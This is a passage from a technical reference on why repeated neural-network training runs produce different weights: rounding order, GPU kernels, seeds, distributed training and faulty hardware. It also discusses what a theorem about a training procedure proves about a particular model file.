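# Training nondeterminism and the question of which trained model a proof covers

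## Training procedure, training run and trained model

Training a neural network produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the network turns an input into an answer. Running the same training program again on the same data with the same settings usually produces somewhat different weights. This variation is called training nondeterminism. Engineers mostly encounter it as an obstacle to debugging, but it also raises a problem for mathematical guarantees, because a theorem about a training program concerns whatever weights the program could produce, while people download and use one particular file.

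Suppose a researcher proves a theorem about a training algorithm. An engineer runs the code twice, with the same data and the same random seed, and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each resulting file. The hashes differ. Is the theorem about one of the files, both, or neither?

In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times on identical inputs, using a GPU, the highly parallel chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern training. The network sorts 2,708 scientific publications into seven classes. The only source of variation left in the program was a single operation that adds numbers in no fixed order. Each of the 1,000 runs produced different weights, although all reached similar values of the loss, the measure of error that training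 reduces. When the researchers used a deterministic version of the operation, the variation disappeared.

The word "model" is too imprecise for the engineer's question. A training procedure is the full recipe of code, data, settings and sources of randomness. A training run is one execution of that procedure on particular machines. A trained model is the set of weights that a run produces. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran one procedure 1,000 times and got 1,000 trained models.

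### Weights and the gradient step

A network usually starts with random weights, and training adjusts them in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch, a small group of examples from the training data, and computes the loss of the current weights on it. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Moving every weight against its gradient lowers the loss on that batch if the move is small enough.

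Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and makes its prediction by multiplying w by the input. If w is 1, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 3, the network predicts 2. With the squared error (2w − 3)² as the loss, the loss is 1 and its gradient, 4(2w − 3), is −4. A step size of 0.1 then moves the weight from 1 to 1.4, which raises the prediction to 2.8 and lowers the loss to 0.04.

In general form the step is

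W(t+1) = U(W(t), batch, settings),

where W(t) stands for all the weights after t steps and U for the update rule. The settings include the step size and the choice of optimizer, the formula that turns a gradient into a change of weights. Many optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, a framework for proving facts about neural networks in the proof-checking language Lean, therefore write the rule with one more input, the optimizer's state.

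A run is a long sequence of such steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a single-bit difference early on carries into every later step. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose training run had 80,957 steps.

### Seeds, rounding, checkpoints and hashes

Training involves random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order in which examples go into batches. Computers make these choices with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same generator with the same seed gives the same sequence. A program usually has several generators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets separate seeds for Python, for the numerical library NumPy and for the training library PyTorch on processor and GPU,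 plus one that affects ordering inside Python. *TabOmics* (2026) presents a small model for tables of biological data. Its developers published their recipe with the recorded seeds, but they had fixed this last seed only after several stages of training, so the recorded seeds are not enough to regenerate the artificial tables used in those stages. According to Donaghy and colleagues, a single seed also produces three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

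Even when every seed is fixed, rounding can make two training runs produce different models. Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of nearly every operation to the nearest number they can store. With three significant digits, for example, 1.00 + 0.004 is rounded to 1.00. The total of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs on parallel hardware. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports this effect in a family of image-recognition networks, where runs with the same seeds for starting weights and batches produced different trained models. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), each run uses a single random-number generator in a documented order, but repeated runs of one configuration still differ in loss by up to about 0.02 nats.

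A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer's state, from which a run can continue after an interruption. Donaghy and colleagues published one for every 100 steps. Their run took seven segments, and they checked each restart by comparing hashes on the steps that the new segment repeated. This check works because they designed their system for exact repetition, which ordinary training does not provide. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a study of robot control, two of the runs each continued for about two days as two processes from a single checkpoint. Every state that these processes saved is a valid continuation, so the procedure, the seed and even a shared checkpoint did not determine a single successor. Nobody can regenerate these runs bit for bit from their seeds.

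A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing any bit of the file changes the string. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) ran each experiment twice on the same hardware and compared MD5 hashes of all the weights to confirm that training was repeatable. Equal hashes are strong evidence of equal weights if nobody is cheating. Attackers can construct different files with the same MD5 hash, so a contested case calls for a newer hash function. Unequal hashes show only that the files differ, whether in the last digit of one weight or because they hold unrelated networks. A hash also doesn't show how a model behaves or where it came from. Measuring similarity requires a different method, such as the one *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) uses to detect pirated networks.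 It computes codes that stay close for similar networks, counts the positions where two codes differ, and treats the networks as similar if the count is below a threshold.

### Training as a function of data, seed and environment

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, write a trained model as w = A(S), where S is the training data and A is an algorithm that may make random choices. Two more arguments bring out everything that settles the outcome:

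w = A(S, r, e).

Here r is the seed and e is the environment, which consists of the hardware, the software libraries and the timing of threads (streams of instructions that a chip executes in parallel). Code and settings belong to A. The procedure is A with its data and its rule for choosing a seed. A run uses a particular r and e and produces w. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, gives a similar list of what jointly determines a model, and adds that the random numbers a run draws depend on the scheduling of distributed machines as well as on the seed. This means r and e are not completely separate.

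Some parts of e do not appear in any configuration file, and *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) lists several. GPU libraries choose among algorithms according to the available memory and the shapes of the arrays. Some operations add numbers in the order the threads finish. Helper processes deliver batches in an order that depends on how the operating system schedules them. The paper's experiments also ran under a time limit, so a run on a slower or busier machine completes fewer passes before the cutoff. In that case e changes the number of training steps, which is a much larger difference than rounding.

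For fixed S and r, a procedure corresponds to a set of possible models, one for each environment e that could occur, though several environments may give the same weights. Deterministic training on a given machine reduces the set to one model.

Most theorems about training leave e out. The main result of Hardt and colleagues concerns generalization error, the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data from the same source. They call an algorithm ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most ε, and they prove that the expected generalization error of such an algorithm is then at most ε in size. For gradient steps on a smooth convex loss, one whose graph is bowl-shaped, they obtain

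ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T),

where n is the number of training examples, L limits how steep the loss can be, and the α's are the step sizes, which must not be too large. The expectation runs over the draw of the data and over the algorithm's own random choices. Every symbol in the bound belongs to the data, the loss or the algorithm. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) likewise counts two sources of randomness, the process that generates the data and the randomization of the algorithm.

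Machine-checked proofs account for r better than for e. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, built a training system called Certigrad and proved in Lean that the gradients it samples are correct on average. In their formalization, a random program takes the generator as an explicit input. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) similarly translates a random program into an ordinary function that receives its random samples as an argument. The Certigrad proof, however, concerns real numbers of infinite precision. To run the system, Selsam and colleagues replaced these with floating-point numbers, which they concede "technically invalidates the specification", and used a fast library for matrix arithmetic that the proof does not cover. They answer that rounding errors are well understood, that further proofs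 could in principle rule them out, and that they differ in kind from the algorithmic mistakes the method is meant to catch. This is a fair answer for finding bugs, and Certigrad did train as well as a standard system in their test, but it is less adequate for drawing a conclusion about the exact weights in a file.

TorchLean models part of e mathematically. The same network definition can use exact real numbers in one proof and 32-bit floating-point numbers in another, so a theorem can cover rounded arithmetic. The GPU code remains an external interface that the proofs do not verify. George and colleagues warn more generally that people may prove a property of one object while the deployed system executes another.

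### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When someone calls a model "proven" because of a theorem about its training, the word may stand for any of these:

- "The procedure has property P": every model that the procedure can produce has P.
- "This model came from the procedure": some run of the procedure produced exactly these weights.
- "This model has property P": the weights in this file have P, whatever their history.

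A proof about the procedure shows that a model has property P only when combined with evidence that the procedure produced that model. In symbols, if A(S, r, e) has P for all r and e, and w = A(S, r, e) for some r and e, then w has P. Without both premises, one must prove P of the model directly. A theorem that holds for every environment covers both of the engineer's files, while a theorem about exact arithmetic, strictly speaking, covers neither. A bound on an average, like that of Hardt and colleagues, establishes nothing about a single file without further argument.

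Proving something about a training procedure is separate from showing that the procedure produced a particular model. The debate over machine unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a trained model, illustrates the difference. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) note that a gradient step uses an average over a batch. A dishonest trainer can look for another batch, without the person's record, that has nearly the same average gradient, and then present the old model as the product of a dataset that never held the record. The same weights could therefore have come from either dataset, and inspecting them does not show which one was used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of unlearning requires both a procedure with the right properties and auditable evidence that the model's owner carried it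 out. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that even retraining from scratch, the most thorough remedy, demonstrates nothing to an outside observer. Hatta observes that releasing only the weights, only the code or only the data does not let anyone check whether the disclosed procedure produced the weights.

Knowing where a model came from is also not enough without a theorem about the model. Donaghy and colleagues designed Open-1B so that outsiders can repeat any step of its training and compare the result exactly. This gives unusually strong evidence of the model's origin, but they add that it does not remove the model's biases. An auditor can learn what went into the training but still has to assess separately whether the resulting model is safe or fair.

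Some properties of a trained model can be proved from its weights alone, without knowing how training produced them. TorchLean, for instance, implements a method that takes a range of inputs, computes bounds on the values at each layer, and checks whether the final bounds satisfy the property. This check works on a file of unknown origin. Ordinary testing also needs only the weights, though it does not provide a proof. The TabOmics paper notes that others can reproduce its evaluation from the released weights, even though nobody can rebuild those weights bit for bit. But this approach works only for properties that the weights themselves determine, such as a limit on how far an output can move when the input changes slightly. Whether training used a particular person's record is a fact about the training run, so establishing it requires evidence of where the weights came from.

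## Why two runs of the same training code differ

Two runs with the same code, data and seed can differ only because of their environment. Most differences start as rounding differences in the last digits of a sum. A change of environment can also alter which examples enter a batch, and occasionally a defective chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error.

Anyone repeating a run needs to know whether a cause of variation acts even on the same machine or only when the machine changes. Donaghy and colleagues separate two properties that people often conflate. A program is deterministic if it returns the same bits every time on the same machine in the same environment. It is bitwise reproducible if it also returns the same bits on different kinds of hardware. A training run can therefore be deterministic on one GPU and still produce different weights on another model of GPU.

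### Rounding and the order of addition

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1000, gets 1004 and rounds this to 1000. Adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If the computer starts with the two 4s, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. In short:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010.

Unlike exact addition, rounded addition isn't associative, which means that the grouping of the numbers can change the total. Rounding discards small numbers if the program adds them to a large one individually, but not if it first adds them together into a sum big enough to change the rounded total. Computers round to a fixed number of binary digits rather than decimal ones, but the effect is the same.

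Numerical analysts describe the precision of a number format by its unit roundoff u, the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause. It is 0.005 for three decimal digits and about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32). For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in the training of large models, it is 1/256, or about 0.004. When a program adds n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, each of them passes through at most n − 1 additions, and each addition multiplies it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. Leaving out much smaller terms, this gives the standard worst-case bound:

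|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

In the example above, the bound is 2 × 0.005 × 1008, or about 10, and the actual errors are 8 and 2. The bound holds for every order of addition, so two orders can give results that differ by at most twice the bound.

The guarantee weakens as sums get longer. For a million positive numbers in float32, the bound allows an error of about 6 percent. In bfloat16, it reaches 100 percent at 257 numbers. Large errors can occur in practice. A program that adds up ones in bfloat16, one at a time, gets stuck at 256, because 257 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Matrix kernels therefore commonly keep their running totals in float32 even when the inputs have 16 bits (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*). This makes the differences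 between orders of addition smaller but doesn't remove them.

When the positive and negative terms of a sum nearly cancel, the total is small but the sum of absolute values stays large, so the bound permits a much larger relative error than it would if all the terms had the same sign. Gradients are often sums of this kind, because raising a weight may reduce the loss on some examples in a batch and increase it on others.

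The total error is usually far below the worst case because some roundings go up and others go down. If the individual errors were independent and averaged zero, their total would tend to grow with the square root of n instead of with n. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2024) says that this kind of probabilistic analysis can give much sharper bounds than the classical theory, but that existing results typically assume errors that average zero. Whether rounding errors on a GPU are independent and average zero is an empirical question.

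### Causes inside one machine

A GPU executes an operation as a kernel, a small program that runs on thousands of threads in parallel. Many kernels perform a reduction, which combines many numbers into one, usually by adding them. When several threads have to add to the same memory cell, the simplest method is atomic addition, which lets only one thread at a time read the cell, add its number and write the result back. This prevents lost contributions but doesn't fix the order of the additions, and small scheduling delays change that order from one execution to the next. Because the order affects rounding, atomic addition can give different results on the same machine with the same seed and data.

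*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training at ByteDance, shows that scatter-add, an operation that adds values into positions given by a list of indices, can produce different outputs from identical inputs. Over many executions, the outputs spread up to about 0.003 on either side of their mean. Fixing the order of the additions made every execution produce the same bits.

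Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum of products. One GPU core can compute the whole sum, or several cores can each add up part of it and then combine their partial totals, a method called split-K. Adding 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right, again with three significant digits, gives 1000. If one core adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, the partial totals are 1000 and 8, and their sum rounds to 1010.

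How the work is split depends on the GPU model, library version and matrix shapes, so this cause mainly produces differences between machines, or between calls of different sizes on one machine. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, stresses that a matrix kernel returns identical bits whenever it receives identical inputs in the same configuration. Zhang and colleagues describe an exception in split-K kernels, where thread scheduling can affect the order in which partial totals are combined, so repeated runs on one machine can differ too.

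Software libraries also choose among several algorithms for the same operation. NVIDIA's cuDNN library normally picks one by rules of thumb based on the shape, memory layout and number format of the input. PyTorch users can turn on a benchmarking mode instead, in which cuDNN times several algorithms and keeps the fastest. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *What is the differenc between cudnn.deterministic and .cudnn.benchmark?*, other programs on the same computer can affect the timings and so the choice. Results can therefore change between runs on one machine, even if the user has restricted cuDNN to deterministic algorithms, because two such algorithms may add numbers in different orders. PyTorch's manual accordingly treats benchmarking and deterministic algorithms as separate settings. Without benchmarking, the rules of thumb usually give the same choice on the same machine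 but may give a different one on another machine.

The remaining causes generally appear only when the hardware, the compiled program or its configuration changes. One is how the chip computes a × b + c, a pattern that occurs throughout matrix arithmetic. It can round the product and then round the sum, or it can execute a fused multiply-add, which rounds only once at the end. With three significant digits, computing 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 in separate steps gives 0, because the product 1.0201 rounds to 1.02. The fused instruction gives 0.0001. According to Donaghy and colleagues, compilers use fusion opportunistically and make different choices for different chips. The choice is fixed once the program is compiled, so repeated runs on the same machine agree.

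Numbers very close to zero cause a similar discrepancy. Float32 represents numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude with reduced precision, and computing with these subnormal numbers is slow. Donaghy and colleagues report that ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default, whereas Apple GPUs replace them with zero. The same tiny gradient can therefore stay nonzero on one machine and become zero on another. A single machine with the same settings handles it the same way in every run.

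Random number generators can make two runs differ much more than rounding does. Even with the same seed, they give different sequences on different kinds of chip. NVIDIA's generator also spreads its work over thousands of parallel lanes, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that the number each lane draws depends on how the program divided the computation. The same seed can therefore give different random choices on two NVIDIA GPUs, or on one GPU after an array changes size. Two runs with different random draws diverge immediately and completely. A fixed seed normally prevents this on an unchanged machine, but if the programmer forgets to set one, the draws differ in every run.

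These mechanisms suggest that much of what engineers describe as GPU randomness is a repeatable difference between configurations. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, a LessWrong post, also supports this. It reports running trained models in dozens of setups, nearly all of which returned identical bits as long as the settings stayed the same. The differences between setups were also consistent. These results may not hold for training, which involves more operations than running a finished model, including gradient computations.

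### Measurements from 2024

Shanmugavelu and colleagues, whose 1,000 differently weighted networks were described at the start of this reference, also measured the effect on single sums and single operations. They first summed lists of random 64-bit floating-point numbers, then shuffled each list and summed it again. The two totals differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for lists of 100 numbers and by a few times 10⁻¹³ for lists of a million. The differences for a million numbers are far below the worst-case bound of about 10⁻⁴, but still large enough to matter in some scientific software. The chemistry program CP2K, for example, has tests that accept an error of only 10⁻¹⁴.

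The researchers then compared ways of adding a million numbers on a GPU. In one method, each block of threads adds its own numbers in a fixed pattern, and atomic additions combine the block totals. They ran this method 10,000 times on each of 100 lists and compared every result with a fixed-order sum. When the numbers were all positive, the largest relative deviation grew with the square root of the list's length, as the probabilistic argument predicts. It grew faster for lists centred on zero, where positive and negative numbers cancel. On the three GPUs they tested, a fixed-order sum was at most about 8 percent slower than the fastest method, so they saw little reason to use atomic additions for plain sums.

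They then examined the operations that PyTorch's documentation listed as nondeterministic, using an NVIDIA H100 GPU and 10,000 executions. To compare two output arrays A and B with D entries each, they took the average relative difference

V = (1/D) · Σ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ| / |Aᵢ|,

and also counted the share of entries that differed at all. Only a handful of the listed operations varied in practice. The largest average difference was 5 × 10⁻⁶, for index_add, which adds rows of one array into chosen rows of another. For large arrays, nearly every execution of index_add and of the related operation scatter_reduce gave a unique output. The documentation was not fully reliable either: when the researchers requested a deterministic version of scatter_reduce, the program stopped with an error.

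The network that they trained 1,000 times, a graph neural network with two layers, learns from the citations between publications as well as from their text. The operation that varied between its runs was index_add. To separate the effect of training from the effect of using the finished model, the researchers repeated the experiment under four conditions:

| Training | Use of the trained model | Average relative difference in outputs | Share of outputs that differed |
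|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic | Nondeterministic | 2.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 12% |
| Nondeterministic | Deterministic | 4.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| Nondeterministic | Nondeterministic | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% |

Training caused more variation than using the trained model did, but use alone changed about one output in eight. Different answers from two trained models therefore don't prove that their weights differ. In this case, deterministic training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18.

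The network was tiny and trained for only ten passes over its data, on one GPU. The measurements were also made with the PyTorch version and hardware of the time. The mechanism carries over to larger systems, but the differences may be larger or smaller there.

### Whether rounding error behaves like random noise

Shanmugavelu and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that the environment's effect on training is independent Gaussian noise, a common assumption, and found none. In their own tests, the deviations approached a Gaussian distribution when only the block totals went through atomic additions, but not when every number did. Independent Gaussian noise would be convenient for a theorem about training, because one could add a noise term to the update rule and compute its consequences.

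*Is GPU Numerical Noise Really Random?*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), also rejects the assumption. Its abstract is nearly identical to that of Yashwanth's paper, which gives the full design. Yashwanth multiplied random vectors of 512 numbers by random matrices to obtain 1,024 outputs, once with each vector alone and once with it as the first in a batch of 16. The two results are mathematically equal, but the software uses different kernels for each. Over 10,000 trials, the typical difference per output was 0.0012 in bfloat16 and 0.0005 in float16, a 16-bit format with more digits and a smaller range than bfloat16.

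If the outputs were a classifier's scores, an error could change which class scores highest. Independent Gaussian errors of the measured size would do so in about 136 of 10,000 trials in bfloat16 and 17 in float16, but Yashwanth observed no such changes.

He explains this by correlation. If the errors in different outputs tend to move together, they shift all the scores without changing their ranking. To test the idea he estimated the covariance matrix Σ of the errors. Its diagonal entries show how much each output's error varies, and the other entries show how far the errors of two outputs vary together. He then computed the share of the matrix that lies off the diagonal:

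R = Σᵢ≠ⱼ |Σᵢⱼ| / Σᵢ,ⱼ |Σᵢⱼ|.

R would be zero if the errors were independent and the number of trials were unlimited. He found that R was 47 percent in float16 and 9 percent in bfloat16, and concluded that GPU rounding error is structured.

The evidence against Gaussian noise is stronger than the evidence for correlation. With 10,000 trials, chance alone makes each estimated covariance differ from zero by about 1 percent of the variance, and the matrix has 1,023 times as many entries off the diagonal as on it. Independent Gaussian errors would therefore give an R of about 89 percent, well above both reported values. Another explanation fits the numbers at least as well. Both kernels may add in higher precision and round to 16 bits only at the end, in which case most of their outputs would agree exactly and a few would differ by a whole rounding step. Such errors could be independent of each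 other and would still hardly ever change the ranking.

The experiment also compares two kernels rather than repeated runs of one. Its differences are structured in a simpler sense too, because the same inputs and pair of kernels give the same differences every time. Averaging over repeats on one machine doesn't remove these errors. For a proof about training, bounding the size of rounding errors is safer than assuming a distribution for them.

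### Many machines

Large models train on hundreds or thousands of GPUs. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, each worker holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch. The number of workers can change which examples go into each batch. Suppose there are eight examples, numbered 0 to 7, and each step uses four of them. If two workers each hold a block of four examples and contribute the first two, the first batch contains examples 0, 1, 4 and 5. If four workers each hold a block of two and contribute the first one, it contains 0, 2, 4 and 6. The two runs would take different first steps even in exact arithmetic.

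According to Donaghy and colleagues, conventional data loaders normally return data in an order that is repeatable for a given layout of machines but changes when the layout changes. Each worker has its own random generator and its own queue of prepared batches. Repeated runs with the same number of workers can agree, provided the order of delivery doesn't depend on timing.

After computing their gradients, the workers combine them in an all-reduce, a communication step that adds up the gradients and gives each worker the result. One pattern for the addition is a ring, in which each piece of the gradient passes from worker to worker and collects one contribution at a time. Another is a tree, in which pairs of workers add their contributions first, and then pairs of pairs. The two can give different results if each sum is rounded to three significant digits. When four workers contribute 1000,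 4, 4 and 4 to the gradient for one weight, a ring that starts at the first worker gives 1000, and a tree gives 1010.

This order can change between repeats on the same cluster. Zheng and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's communication library inspects the network at run time and selects a communication pattern and number of parallel channels to suit it. A failed network card or a drop in bandwidth can change that selection. When the researchers ran one training configuration on five network layouts, changing nothing else, the loss curves separated within 100 steps, by up to roughly 0.01.

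Some models are too large for one GPU, so engineers also divide individual layers among several GPUs, an arrangement known as tensor parallelism. Zhang and colleagues show that only one way of dividing a layer creates a new sum. If each GPU holds some columns of the weight matrix W, it computes some of the outputs completely, and the program only has to place the results side by side. If each GPU holds some rows, it computes a partial result for every output, and the GPUs must add these together:

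XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C,

where X is the layer's input and C is the number of GPUs. Changing C regroups the terms of every sum. This happens even when the method of addition is itself deterministic, so two clusters that are each perfectly repeatable can disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues measured the consequence for finished models. When they ran the language model Qwen3-8B on a set of competition mathematics problems with one, two, four and eight GPUs, its accuracy varied by more than 4 percent. Training uses the same divided layers, and there the differences enter the gradients.

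Changing the cluster size usually introduces several of these causes at once, because the training software divides the work differently and picks different kernels for each size. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on 64 and on 128 GPUs. The loss curves of these two healthy clusters differed more than those of a healthy and a defective 64-GPU cluster, so a legitimate hardware change can look worse than a fault to someone who sees only the curves.

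Changes of this kind are routine in long runs because hardware fails. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when training on 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, the 54 days Meta spent training Llama 3 would include about 470 failures. After a failure, the job typically resumes from a checkpoint, often on replacement machines or on fewer machines.

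A restart need not change the result if the checkpoint contains everything that affects the next step and the new machines add gradients in the same order as the old ones. Besides the weights and the optimizer's state, Donaghy and colleagues save how many documents the run has taken from each source, how many passes it has made over each source, the exact state of the random generator that mixes the sources, and the leftover text that did not fill the last training example. Without such details, the resumed run may skip or repeat data, or draw different random numbers. If the replacement machines have a different network layout, the order of the gradient sums changes even when the checkpoint is complete.

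### Generation and training in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, a scoring method assigns each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The model therefore produces its own training data, so a slight shift in the weights can change the data, unlike in the ordinary training described so far. A rounding difference can change one generated word, and then the rest of the answer, its reward and the next gradient may all differ.

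For speed, engineers usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. In the basic algorithm REINFORCE, the update for an answer a with reward R(a) is

W ← W + μ · R(a) · ∇ log π(a, W),

where μ is the step size and π(a, W) is the probability that the model with weights W gives to a. The formula assumes that the probability in the gradient is the same one with which the model generated the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the generation program typically spreads each layer over several GPUs while the training program doesn't, so the two compute different probabilities from identical weights. The mismatch can make training unstable or even cause it to collapse. It is more severe in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through a few specialized parts of the network. In such a model, a tiny change in a score can send the word to entirely different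 parts.

Many systems also generate asynchronously: the generation program keeps producing answers while the training program updates the weights. By the time training uses an answer, the weights that produced it may be several updates old, depending on how long the answer took and how busy the machines were. If the training program takes answers in the order they finish, which answers share a batch also depends on timing. Repeated runs on one cluster can therefore train on different data, and not only differ in the last digits of their results, even if every kernel is deterministic. Repeating such a run exactly would require a record of which answers entered each update and which version of the weights produced them.

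### Hardware that computes wrongly

The hardware works as designed in all the cases so far, but in silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without an error message. A theorem that allows for every order of rounding still assumes that each addition is correct, so it doesn't cover a run in which a defective chip corrupted the weights.

These faults are rare on a single chip but common across a large cluster. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred once every week or two while training its Gemini models.

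Meta's figure includes only cases that interrupted the run. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for errors that don't interrupt the run by adding checks to production training at ByteDance. The checks compare two computations that should give the same result. For example, training often computes an intermediate result twice to save memory, and the two copies should have identical bits. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as a loss that was no longer a number, and the other 15 would have gone unnoticed without the checks.

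This comes to one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which agrees with Google's estimate. The true rate is probably higher, because the system checked only a random sample of some operations and never checked others, and the researchers found one more faulty GPU by other means. The rate fell as they removed defective GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and 5 in the second.

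A faulty GPU fails intermittently. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on one such GPU under identical settings, and only one run diverged. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication and ran the responsible kernel 920,000 times. One entry should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Errors appeared only for inputs in certain numerical ranges. Testing the hardware beforehand therefore has limited value. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests take hours, and they caught only two of eight machines that had already corrupted training.

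Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that many had worked properly at first. About a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40 percent after around a year of use. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. In several runs the loss jumped suddenly, at different steps, while others proceeded normally. A software bug would usually appear at the same step each time, and the irregular pattern eventually led the engineers to a defective GPU.

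The effect on the trained model can be hard to see. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. They trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. Since all healthy machines produced identical results under this setup, the researchers could attribute any difference within a pair to corruption. To measure the damage to a single step, they copied the healthy weights to the faulty machine after each update and computed

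‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖,

the size of the error in the faulty gradient g′ relative to the correct gradient g. The worst value over all steps ranged from about 10⁻¹⁵ on one machine to 5 percent on another.

When the errors accumulated during pretraining, the first phase of training on general text, the loss stayed similar on both machines, but the weights diverged toward different solutions. Further training on a specific task gave similar performance on most of the faulty machines. On some, however, the loss jumped, and in certain cases the corruption ruined the weights completely. A normal loss curve therefore does not show that the hardware worked correctly.

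Experiments with artificial faults support this. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a model's arrays by 1 or 10 percent during training. The loss initially changed by less than 5 percent, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao injected faults into language model pretraining and found that the damage depends on which bit changes, in which kernel and at which stage of the computation (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026). A fault in one place can still disturb the whole training process. Artificial faults allow controlled comparisons, but Ma and colleagues caution that they may not resemble the faults of real defective chips.

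Ordinary nondeterminism makes corruption harder to detect. If healthy GPUs already disagree in the last digits, a small discrepancy could be either rounding or a fault. The researchers in all three studies of real defective hardware therefore first made the computations they compared deterministic, so that healthy machines would produce identical results. Even then, a mismatch doesn't always mean a chip is defective. Lei and colleagues traced one alarm to a bug in the training software, which had read invalid input and written outside its assigned memory.

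## How far apart repeated runs end up

A rounding difference between two runs in one gradient is far too small for a user to notice. Later training steps can shrink it, or enlarge it until the runs produce clearly different networks.

### How a small difference grows

Suppose two runs of a one-weight network have reached the weights w and w + δ, and both take a gradient step of size η on the same batch. If δ is small, their gradients differ by about hδ, where h is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which the gradient changes with the weight. After the step, the difference is

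δ′ ≈ (1 − ηh) · δ.

For the loss (2w − 3)² from the earlier example, h is 8, so with a step size of 0.1, each step removes four fifths of the difference. The difference grows if h is negative, as it is near a maximum of the loss, or if the step size is so large that ηh exceeds 2.

A network with many weights has a matrix of curvatures, so one step can shrink differences in some directions and stretch them in others. Let ρ be the largest factor by which any step stretches a difference. As long as the difference stays small, its size after t steps satisfies

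‖δ_t‖ ≤ ρᵗ · ‖δ₀‖.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent bound from standard dynamical systems theory. The bound allows exponential growth if ρ is greater than 1.

For example, a difference that starts at 10⁻⁸ and grows by 1 percent per step reaches 0.0002 after 1,000 steps and 1 after about 1,850. At 0.1 percent per step, it takes about 18,400 steps to reach 1, which is still less than a quarter of the run that produced Open-1B. More precise arithmetic delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it. In the 1 percent case, a starting difference 1,000 times smaller adds only about 700 steps.

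Rounding also adds a new difference at every step. If each step contributes at most r, two runs that start with equal weights can be as far apart as

r · (ρᵗ − 1) / (ρ − 1)

after t steps. With r = 10⁻⁸ and ρ = 1.01, this reaches 1 after about 1,390 steps. With ρ = 0.99, on the other hand, it never exceeds 10⁻⁶, because each step removes some of the earlier differences.

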